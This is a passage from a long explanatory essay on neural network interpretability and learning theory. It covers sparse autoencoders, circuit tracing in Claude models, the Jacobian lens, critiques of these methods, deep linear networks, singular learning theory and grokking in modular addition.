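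Interventions can mislead, though. Besides Saphra's worry about switching off widely used neurons, an edit can produce a pattern of activity that no real input would, and the network's response may have little to do with how it normally works.

Replacing a representation with another gives stronger evidence of what it does than switching it off. A damaged network can go wrong in many ways, so if researchers replace the supposed representation of one thing with that of another, and the network gives the right answer for the second thing, damage is an unlikely explanation. Even then, the swap shows only that the representation can steer the output. The network may also have other ways of reaching the same answer.

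### Do different networks learn the same things?

Biderman and colleagues' complaint about neuron 347 is much weaker if every training run produces an indirect-object detector somewhere, because researchers could then describe the detector once and look for it in the next model.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the name "universality" to the idea that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had found curve detectors in four image classifiers with different architectures, including AlexNet. They admitted their evidence was anecdotal, but imagined it might one day lead to a periodic table of visual features.

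Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made the broader claim that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable. To compare two networks, they gave both the same items and listed each item's nearest neighbours, the other items that each network represented most similarly. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than those that did badly. Better language models, given captions, also more closely matched vision models given the corresponding pictures. But the highest score between language and vision was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. Agreement on about one neighbour in six is far from enough for a researcher to use one network's catalogue of representations to interpret another's.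 Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of large differences.

Convergence also supports explaining intelligence by how it is learned. If networks with different architectures and random seeds learn similar representations, the cause must be something they share, and the obvious candidates are the data and the task. Huh and colleagues, for example, argue that the networks are all approaching a model of the reality that produced their data. So a convergent representation may be worth describing, but the reason for it lies in the training setup.

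Sharing a representation also does not make it compact. Every good language model may learn the same facts about balloons, but the list of facts would be just as long. Universality therefore does not answer Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compressibility, although it would mean that researchers had to write the list only once.

### From neurons to features

How far people can interpret a trained network is an empirical question. Most work on interpreting language models starts from the problem that single neurons rarely have a single meaning. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons rather than to a single neuron.

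Two neurons are enough to show how this can work. Suppose concept A is the pattern (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three directions 120 degrees apart. The first neuron takes part in all three, so it looks meaningless by itself. Multiplying the neurons' activity by a concept's pattern, number by number, and adding the products measures how much of that concept the activity contains. When only B is present, the results are −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C. Setting negative results to zero correctly leaves only B. When A and B are both present, the activity is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the same procedure finds only half of each. Packing three concepts into two neurons therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

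A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machinery that learns patterns like these without anyone telling it what the concepts are. Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations, x, at one place in the network. An encoder turns each x into a much longer list of numbers, a, one for each feature, and sets the negative ones to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from a. In the classic version, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

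‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of a)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first part is the rebuilding error. The second is a charge for activity, and it pushes most entries of a to zero, with λ setting the price. Some newer versions drop the charge and simply keep the k largest entries, a rule known as TopK. Finally, researchers read the passages of text that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas".

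This yields a list of features at one place in the model, but does not show how they interact. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain that the interactions are hard to trace because each feature usually combines a great many neurons, each of which transforms its input nonlinearly, so a circuit made of features soon becomes too large to follow. They explored a different tool, the transcoder, which is trained to predict the output of a whole layer of neurons from the layer's input, using features of which only a few are active at a time. A researcher can then trace the connections between features without analyzing individual neurons.

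### Tracing a circuit

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned this into a method for explaining single answers. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Components called attention move information between tokens, and components called MLPs process the information at each token separately. Circuit tracing is a six-step method that replaces the MLPs but not the attention.

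1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Its features at layer k can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and at every later one. The imitated output at layer ℓ is W(1→ℓ)a(1) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ), where a(k) lists the active features at layer k and each W is a table of learned weights.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, after the researchers had removed those the original got wrong or found very easy.
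3. Correct the replacement for one particular prompt, by adding back its errors and copying the original's attention patterns. The two outputs now match exactly.
4. Calculate how strongly each feature affects each later one. The effect of feature s on feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the weight from s to t, and these effects add up to the total input of t. The resulting network of arrows is an attribution graph.
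5. Prune the graph. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers group related ones by hand.
6. Change the features in the original model and see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

The corrections in the third step leave parts of the computation unexplained. The errors appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret, and the copied attention patterns show which information moved between tokens but not why. Matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms either, which is why the last step matters so much. Training penalizes a transcoder for active features, and a feature can contribute to any later layer, so the transcoder may learn to compute in one step what the original model computes in two.

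### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", and they wanted to know whether it first identifies the state as Texas or uses a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

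The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activated "say Austin". Saying only that the model knows the answer would have missed that the two routes exist side by side.

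They then suppressed each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing Dallas reduced the activity of the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

For the swap, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so the change must have acted on a step between the question and the answer. Similar swaps worked for places that are not American states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

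Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of these edits, which reduces the risk of fitting their explanation to the results. They warn that some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their technique holds early features at fixed values. They give most weight to changes in the model's answers, such as the change to "Sacramento", because the technique doesn't guarantee them.

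The researchers also traced a circuit for rhyme. The model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Replacing them with a feature for "green" changed the final word, but only when the researchers made the change at the line break. The model was trained to predict one token at a time, and someone who knew only that might well have expected it to reach the end of the line before finding a rhyme. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

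The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they have explained, because the prompts weren't a random sample, "satisfying" was their own judgement, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small part of the mechanism. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, reports that researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work. For the Dallas prompt, at least, looking inside answered a question about one model that its training code left open, though it did not explain why training produced both routes.

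### The words behind an answer

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched newer Claude models more generally for representations of things the model could put into words, whether or not it does.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what happens to the final layer when the activations at an earlier layer change very slightly. For a given layer ℓ, they calculated

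J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

where h stands for the activations at a layer, and the average covers a thousand prompts and all pairs of earlier and later positions in them. Multiplying the activations at layer ℓ by J(ℓ), and then applying the model's own final step for turning activations into words, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The top of the list shows what those activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later.

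For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears high on the list in the middle layers, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

They repeated the swap on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The new correct answer ranked first in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, so the model does seem to use "spider" to reach "8". If the direction for "spider" simply contained a little of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

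Usually only about 25 of these word directions are strongly active at once, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but they affect the model's answers far more than this share suggests. The researchers made an independent estimate of how the model represents each intermediate concept and split it into the part that the word directions can express and the part they can't. Across 90 questions, swapping the first part redirected 61 per cent of answers. Swapping the second part, which was much larger, redirected 28 per cent, and this fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from acting through the word directions.

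The model does some things without using these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions at every token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements.

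Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a trained network has a compact middle-level description, like the temperature of a gas. The lens's list of a couple of dozen words is compact. It leaves out most of what the network represents, and nobody could rebuild the model from it, but it supports specific predictions about what will happen to an answer. At least for reasoning in steps, that makes it more like a temperature than their argument suggests. The lens is also crude. It can identify only concepts that are single tokens, it doesn't show how those concepts relate, and some of its lists make no sense to anyone. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether there is anything there to find.

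*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two collaborators reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure of the finer claims about this memory's properties, and expects the lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. He also notes that the lens reveals the variables in a computation but little about how the model calculates them.

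The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of consciousness that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. The two neuroscientists were struck that the models developed a division between workspace and automatic processing although neither the architecture nor the training explicitly required it.

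Nanda guesses that it appeared because many parts of the network need to use the same concept and so have to share a direction for it. In his hypothesis, gradient descent may strengthen a fairly arbitrary direction on any one training example. But if the changes tend even slightly towards the direction for saying the word, that component will add up over many examples while the others cancel out. He says he already suspected that models had such a memory, but only examining trained models showed where it was and what depended on it.

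### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Several experiments have tested the methods on systems where researchers know the right answer. The best known is Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), which predates all of this work. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and the Atari games console. (Kording later wrote about compressibility with Lillicrap.) They had a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, which gave them far better data than any neuroscientist has about a brain, and they treated three video games as the chip's behaviours.

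Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked which games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 affected some games but not others, and some of these removals stopped only Donkey Kong. The transistors involved carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need when the others don't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of them has anything in particular to do with brightness. Their other analyses found structure in the data too, but no combination of them revealed how the chip is organised.

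This result shows that we can't reliably infer what a part is for from what breaks without it, or from what its activity correlates with, and more data would not have helped. Engineers understand the 6502 very well, so the result doesn't show that finished systems are beyond understanding. The comparison with neural networks is also imperfect. The instructions for Donkey Kong were in the game cartridge, so no transistor on the chip could have been specific to the game, whereas a language model's weights contain whatever information the model has about Texas. The Dallas experiment also did more than break things. The nearest equivalent on the chip would be to find where it stores the player's score, change the number, and see the new score appear on the screen. Someone who did that would learn something true about the game, even if they didn't learn much about the chip.

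### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, tested whether the results of sparse autoencoders depend on the network having been trained. They took Pythia language models of various sizes and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions and scored the features automatically. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and another tested whether the explanation predicted when the feature would be active. In many settings, the features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The autoencoders also reconstructed the two kinds of activations about equally well.

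Text has structure before any network processes it, and a random network preserves some of that structure. The word "Dallas" produces a distinctive pattern of activity even when the weights are random, so an autoencoder can find a "Dallas" feature, and the explanation "active on the word Dallas" will be accurate. A feature for sarcasm would be much harder to find in a random network.

The result therefore undermines the use of good scores or plausibly labeled features as evidence that a network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with a random network and measuring how abstract the features are. The finding is much less of a problem for interventions that change an answer in a specific way. A random network has not learned that Austin is the capital of Texas, and no exchange of features will make it answer "Sacramento".

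### Same network, different features

If a model uses one particular set of features, two careful searches should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same activations and varying only the random seed that set their starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found the same kind of disagreement in three language models and at several layers. Autoencoders trained with the classic L1 penalty on feature activity were more consistent than those using TopK, even when equally few features were active.

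The language model was identical in every run, so the disagreement comes from the sparse autoencoders and isn't evidence about whether different models converge. A sparse autoencoder is itself trained, and its training setup doesn't determine a unique set of features. Many different sets reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the random seed helps determine which one the researcher gets. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers should not treat them as a complete list of what the model uses.

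That rules out counting a model's features, or treating the absence of a feature from one autoencoder as evidence that the model lacks the concept. A safety team that searched for a "deception" feature and found none would have learned little. Two autoencoders can divide the same model into different features, and both sets can still have real effects, which researchers can test in the original model.

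The Jacobian lens avoids this problem because it is an average over prompts and uses no second network with a random start. Cross-layer transcoders still have the problem, so with another seed Lindsey and colleagues might have found a different group of features for Texas, or the same group split differently. They would have had to repeat the California swap to check whether their explanation still held.

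## Mathematical theories of how data shapes what is learned

Tracing the Dallas circuit revealed two routes to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not why training produced both. Explaining that would take a theory that derives what a network will learn from its training setup. Nobody has one for a large language model, but researchers have two partial theories. One gives exact answers for networks too simple to do much. The other covers a far wider range of networks, but it describes an idealised learner instead of gradient descent.

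### Canaries, salmon, oaks and roses

A deep linear network is a neural network without the fixed nonlinear function that each unit normally applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Extra layers add nothing to what such a network can compute, because two linear steps in a row amount to one. For example, weights of 1 and 2 produce the same line as weights of 4 and 0.5, because only their product, the slope, matters. But extra layers change how the network learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) solved the equations that describe this learning and found long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error, much like those in simulations of nonlinear networks.

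*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses deep linear networks to model how people learn about living things. The network receives an item and predicts its properties. The smallest example has four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) and seven properties. All four items share one property, such as growing. The canary and the salmon can move, and the oak and the rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

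These facts form a table with a 1 wherever an item has a property and a 0 everywhere else. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits any such table into modes, four in this case. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and has a strength that measures how much of the table it accounts for.

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
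|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | + | + | + | + | 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | + | + | − | − | 1.73 |
| Bird or fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree or flower | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 |

The original table is the sum of the modes, each multiplied by its strength. The animal–plant mode is stronger than the bird–fish mode because it helps predict the properties of all four items, while the bird–fish mode helps with only two.

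### Why strong modes come first

At any moment in training, a two-layer network has learned each mode up to some strength a, which is the product of the mode's strengths in the two layers. If the starting weights are tiny and the modes don't interfere with one another, gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a) / τ

where s is the mode's strength in the data and τ is a constant that depends on the step size. The factor (s − a) is the error that remains, so learning stops when a reaches s. The factor a is there because the network has two layers. The change to a weight in one layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so while both are close to zero, almost nothing happens. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

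a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the starting value. The network has learned half of the mode after a time of (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1).

Suppose two modes have strengths of 4 and 1, both start at 0.01, and τ is 1. The stronger mode is half learned at time ln(399)/8, or about 0.75, and the weaker one at ln(99)/2, or about 2.3.

| Time | Share of strong mode learned | Share of weak mode learned |
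|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 4% |
| 1 | 88% | 7% |
| 2.3 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% |

The network nearly finishes learning the strong mode before it makes visible progress on the weak one. Learning therefore appears to happen in stages, although nobody designed the network that way.

In a single-layer network, by contrast, the factor a disappears from the rate, and both modes reach the halfway point after about 0.69 time units. The order of learning therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data. Nobody could recover that order from the finished predictions, because they are the same for both networks.

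A deep network's predictions can also get worse before they get better. In the table of living things, the value for "a salmon can fly" is the sum of 0.25 from the mode that all items share, 0.25 from the animal–plant mode and −0.5 from the bird–fish mode. If the network learned these modes strictly one after another, its prediction would rise to 0.5 before falling to the correct value of 0. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children who say that worms have bones, something they can't have learned from experience. The researchers prove that a single-layer network never makes errors of this kind.

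### Broad categories before fine ones

Developmental psychologists have found that children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, such as birds versus fish. To explain this, Saxe and colleagues generated artificial data from a family tree. Each property starts at the top as present or absent and has a small chance of flipping along every branch, so items with a recent common ancestor share more properties. They showed mathematically that the modes of such data follow the branches of the tree, and that the modes for broader distinctions are stronger. It follows from the learning curve that a deep network will learn the broad distinctions first.

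The model also reproduces a change in how children generalise. After learning that a pine has a new property, a network early in training extends the property to many other items, while one trained for longer extends it only to similar items. Young children likewise apply a new fact about one animal more widely than older children do.

This is fully an explanation by training, because anyone who knows the correlations in the data can calculate what the network will learn and when. It explains children's learning much less precisely. People learn the name "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin", whereas the theory, applied to ordinary hierarchical data, predicts that the broadest category is learned first. Saxe and colleagues point out that naming studies usually involve older children, so the two findings need not conflict. They also show that the middle level would be learned first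 if categories at that level were sufficiently unlike one another. The theory is therefore compatible with either order, and working out which one it predicts for children would require measuring what they encounter.

The equations also need small learning steps, tiny starting weights, roughly equal strengths in the two layers and largely uncorrelated inputs. They don't apply to a network that has already learned a lot when training begins, such as a language model in the later stages of its training. A linear network can't compute "one or the other but not both" from two inputs, however long it trains.

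### From four items to a language model

Several researchers have tried to extend the theory beyond these limits. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses linear modules to analyse networks of ReLU units, which set negative sums to zero. Others study the plateaus, where the gradient almost vanishes and training slows. Training then moves quickly to another plateau, a pattern known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In a six-layer linear network, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) links the sharp changes between plateaus to increases in the number of independent patterns in the weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists these dynamics among the proposed reasons why networks of different architectures tend to learn simple functions.

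Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied similar mathematics to real text. They began with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a list of numbers based on which words appear near it. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in a hierarchy in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They measured how much more often than chance two words occur together. For words about organisms, they found that this excess falls by about 70 per cent with each extra step between the two words in the hierarchy.

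They then proved that if the excess is positive and shrinks with distance, the modes of a symmetrical tree run from coarse to fine. The first mode doesn't separate the branches, the next strongest splits the tree at the top, and later ones split its branches. They found this pattern in word2vec and in the lists of numbers that Google's language model Gemma 2B uses to turn its final activations into scores for words.

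Their proof doesn't cover Gemma, which is nonlinear and learned in a different way, and it concerns the finished arrangement of the words, not the order in which the model learned them. Still, the match suggests that simple word statistics shape this part of the model. Park and colleagues had explained the arrangement by its usefulness, since it would let a model switch from "bird" to "fish" without disturbing "animal". Nava and Wyart get approximately the same arrangement without assuming any use for it, so it could be a side effect of the kind Saphra warned about. Gemma might still use the arrangement, but only an intervention could show whether it does.

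### How much room a solution has

The deep linear theory explains little about a network that could fit its data in several quite different ways. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, deals with this case. Singular models include those in which different weights compute the same function. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn computes the same function with weights of 1 and 2 as with weights of 4 and 0.5.

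Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Some weight settings near a trained network's own have an error within a small tolerance ε of that network's error. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For the line with one weight, λ is ½ because the error grows with the square of the distance from the best slope, so making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the range of slopes one tenth as wide. With two weights whose product gives the slope, λ is still ½, because changing both weights while keeping their product at 2 doesn't change the error.

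Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that λ is a sum of contributions from different directions. A direction in which the error rises as a square contributes ½, one in which it rises as a fourth power contributes ¼, and an unused direction contributes nothing. In simple cases, λ is therefore half the number of directions in which the data determine the weights. Barez and colleagues explain that a large coefficient indicates a complex solution, which small changes to the weights are likely to spoil.

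The exact learning coefficient is hard to calculate even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds for some of the most difficult weight settings. For larger networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by making small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the error rises.

### When the less accurate solution is more probable

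Most results in singular learning theory concern Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner doesn't move one set of weights downhill. It gives every possible setting a probability and revises all the probabilities as examples arrive. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the theory to compare a simple solution with a more complex and more accurate one. After n examples, the odds between them are approximately

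log [P(simple) / P(complex)] ≈ −(loss gap) × n + (coefficient gap) × log n

The loss gap is the simple solution's extra error on an average example. This error adds up over the examples, so the term grows in proportion to n. The coefficient gap is the complex solution's λ minus the simple solution's. With n examples, only weight settings whose error is within about 1/n of the best remain plausible, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The complex solution has the larger λ, so its volume shrinks faster, which gives the simple solution an advantage that grows with log n. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including some of the effect of the starting probabilities. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that these terms cancel.

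Suppose the loss gap is 0.01 and the coefficient gap is 10, which corresponds to about 20 extra pinned-down directions. After 1,000 examples, the accuracy term is −10 and the simplicity term is about +69, so the simple solution is overwhelmingly more probable. The terms balance at about 9,100 examples. At 10,000 examples they are −100 and about +92, so the additional data alone has shifted the odds to about 2,700 to 1 in favour of the complex solution.

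This goes further than underspecification, because the Bayesian learner can favour the simpler solution even though the complex one fits the data better. If the two fit equally well, the first term vanishes and, as *Patterning* (2026) explains, the coefficient determines which one the learner favours.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) reaches a similar trade-off by treating learning as compression. The learner has to describe both the model and whatever the model fails to predict, using as few symbols as possible. A complex feature takes more symbols to describe, so it is worth including only once there is enough data that its better predictions save more symbols than it adds. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. This supports the general trade-off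 in networks trained in practice, but not the particular formula with λ.

### A test with hidden rules

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example pairs an input with a slightly noisy output, and a hidden rule consisting of eight weights relates inputs to outputs throughout the sequence. The network has to predict each output from the examples before it. All the rules used in training come from a fixed set of M rules.

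There are two good ways to do this. One is ridge regression, which works out the rule from the examples in the sequence, with a slight pull towards zero to allow for noise. It works equally well on rules outside the training set. The other is to memorise the M rules and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. For any finite M, perfect memorisation is more accurate than ridge regression on the training puzzles but worse on new rules. Memorisation also gets more complicated as M grows, while ridge regression does not.

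If gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner that sees more data as training goes on, the number of rules, M, should determine which solutions the network learns and in what order. With very few rules, memorising is simpler and more accurate, so the network should memorise from the start. With more rules, it should learn ridge regression first and switch to memorising later. With a great many, memorising improves accuracy so little that the network should still be using ridge regression when training ends.

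The networks did roughly this. For M between 16 and 128, they approached ridge regression and then switched to memorising, so their error on new rules fell and then rose again. With 362 rules or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there. Other researchers had already seen the temporary phase, so checking the complexity estimates was more informative. The estimated coefficient of the memorising networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary phase began, as the explanation requires.

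Some of the results fit the theory less well. The coefficient stopped rising above 32 rules, perhaps because the networks had memorised only imperfectly. The theory implies that networks should always end up memorising, but those trained on many rules kept using ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues couldn't tell whether those networks lacked capacity, needed more training or showed a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. The trade-off in this form also doesn't explain grokking, in which a network memorises first and later finds a simpler general solution. Carroll and colleagues think the terms left out of the formula may account for it.

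### Brackets in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, using 154 checkpoints saved during its training. The task was to close nested brackets with the right kind of bracket. They first used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components. Removing the part of the activity that tracks which brackets are open reduced accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random parts of the same size made little difference. They then compared the circuit with the geometry of the error around each component's weights.

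A component whose weights affect the error steeply should matter more to the task. From one checkpoint to the next, steepness and the effect of removing a component tended to change together, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was nearly the same, 0.50, when Ji and colleagues paired each component's steepness with the typical removal effect across the whole model, so much of the agreement reflects a trend that the components share. A count of pinned-down directions is closer to what λ measures and was more specific to each component. Yet for the 26 circuit components, changes in this count correlated at only 0.09 with changes in the removal effect. Ji and colleagues suggest that the count hardly changes because a circuit component grows stronger in directions that the data already pin down.

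They also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ. At this scale, the random nudges moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the model's immediate surroundings. When they kept the nudges small enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the entire estimate, and at one typical setting the next correction was about 0.03 per cent of it. Carroll and colleagues used the same kind of sampling, so their estimates call for some caution, although the method may work better on their network, which was several hundred times smaller.

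### What the theories leave to inspection

For a linear network, the training setup explains the representations almost completely. If the starting weights are small, Saxe and colleagues can calculate how similar the network's representations of any two items will be at any point in training, though not what a single unit will respond to. The calculation doesn't work for large starting weights, because networks that start with them can learn the same predictions but represent the items differently. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that in two-layer linear networks, similar representations don't guarantee similar functions, or the reverse. It also shows that a network has much less freedom in how it represents a task if it has to withstand noise in its weights. Knowing what function a network computes is therefore not always enough to work out how it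 computes it, even when the network is linear.

Singular learning theory depends much more on inspection. Its formula compares two solutions but doesn't find them. Carroll and colleagues knew which solutions to compare because earlier researchers had already identified the two best predictors for the puzzles. In a language model, someone would first have to discover the candidate solutions, probably by examining trained networks. The coefficient is itself a measurement of a particular set of weights, and Ji and colleagues accept that it can't show which computation a change in it reflects. But a program can measure it for every component at every checkpoint, while people still have to piece circuits together largely by hand.

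In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a much more complete theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict coarse statistics of training and its results. They count deep linear networks among its solvable cases and compare them to the harmonic oscillator in physics. They expect the theory to work alongside mechanistic interpretability as physics works alongside biology.

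They also acknowledge that no one has yet found a simple description of real data, which is the difficulty Lindsay raised about ImageNet. Saxe and colleagues' smallest example has a table of 28 entries, and Carroll and colleagues generated their rules from a known formula. Nava and Wyart used real text but studied only one kind of relation between single words.

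## What is seen when networks are followed through training

The mathematical theories cover simple networks or idealised learners, so researchers usually have to study how other networks learn by observing them during training. They save checkpoints, measure the same internal property in each, and compare changes in that property with changes in the network's behaviour.

Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes an example from his own research. "Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", and a language model has to use the neighbouring word to tell which. Trott and a colleague compared the models' representations of such words in different phrases with people's judgements of how related the meanings were. The match began to improve sharply after about 1,000 training steps. They then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the parts of an attention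 layer that each draw information from their own selection of earlier tokens. In the smallest model, two heads in one layer started to draw on words like "marinated" at about the time the model improved.

The match in timing is only a correlation, so the researchers also switched these heads off at every checkpoint. Early in training, before the model could tell the meanings apart, this made no difference. Later it lowered performance more than switching off random heads did. Performance never collapsed completely, particularly in larger models, where several heads seemed to do the same job.

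### A clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues followed a network through training and could describe its finished computation almost completely. The network, a one-layer transformer, learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 makes 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

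The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent. This is called grokking. From its outputs alone, the network seems to have learned nothing for thousands of passes and then suddenly learned to add.

Before investigating the delay, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle. In one version of this, each step of 1 is 14/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because 113 steps make exactly 14 turns. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with rules from school trigonometry, such as

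cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores every possible answer c. The score is approximately

score(c) = sum over k of αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to add, αₖ sets how much each wave counts, and k takes five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single value of k would leave little room for error. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 misses by only 1/113 of a turn and scores 0.998. If all five waves count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, while the right one scores 5.

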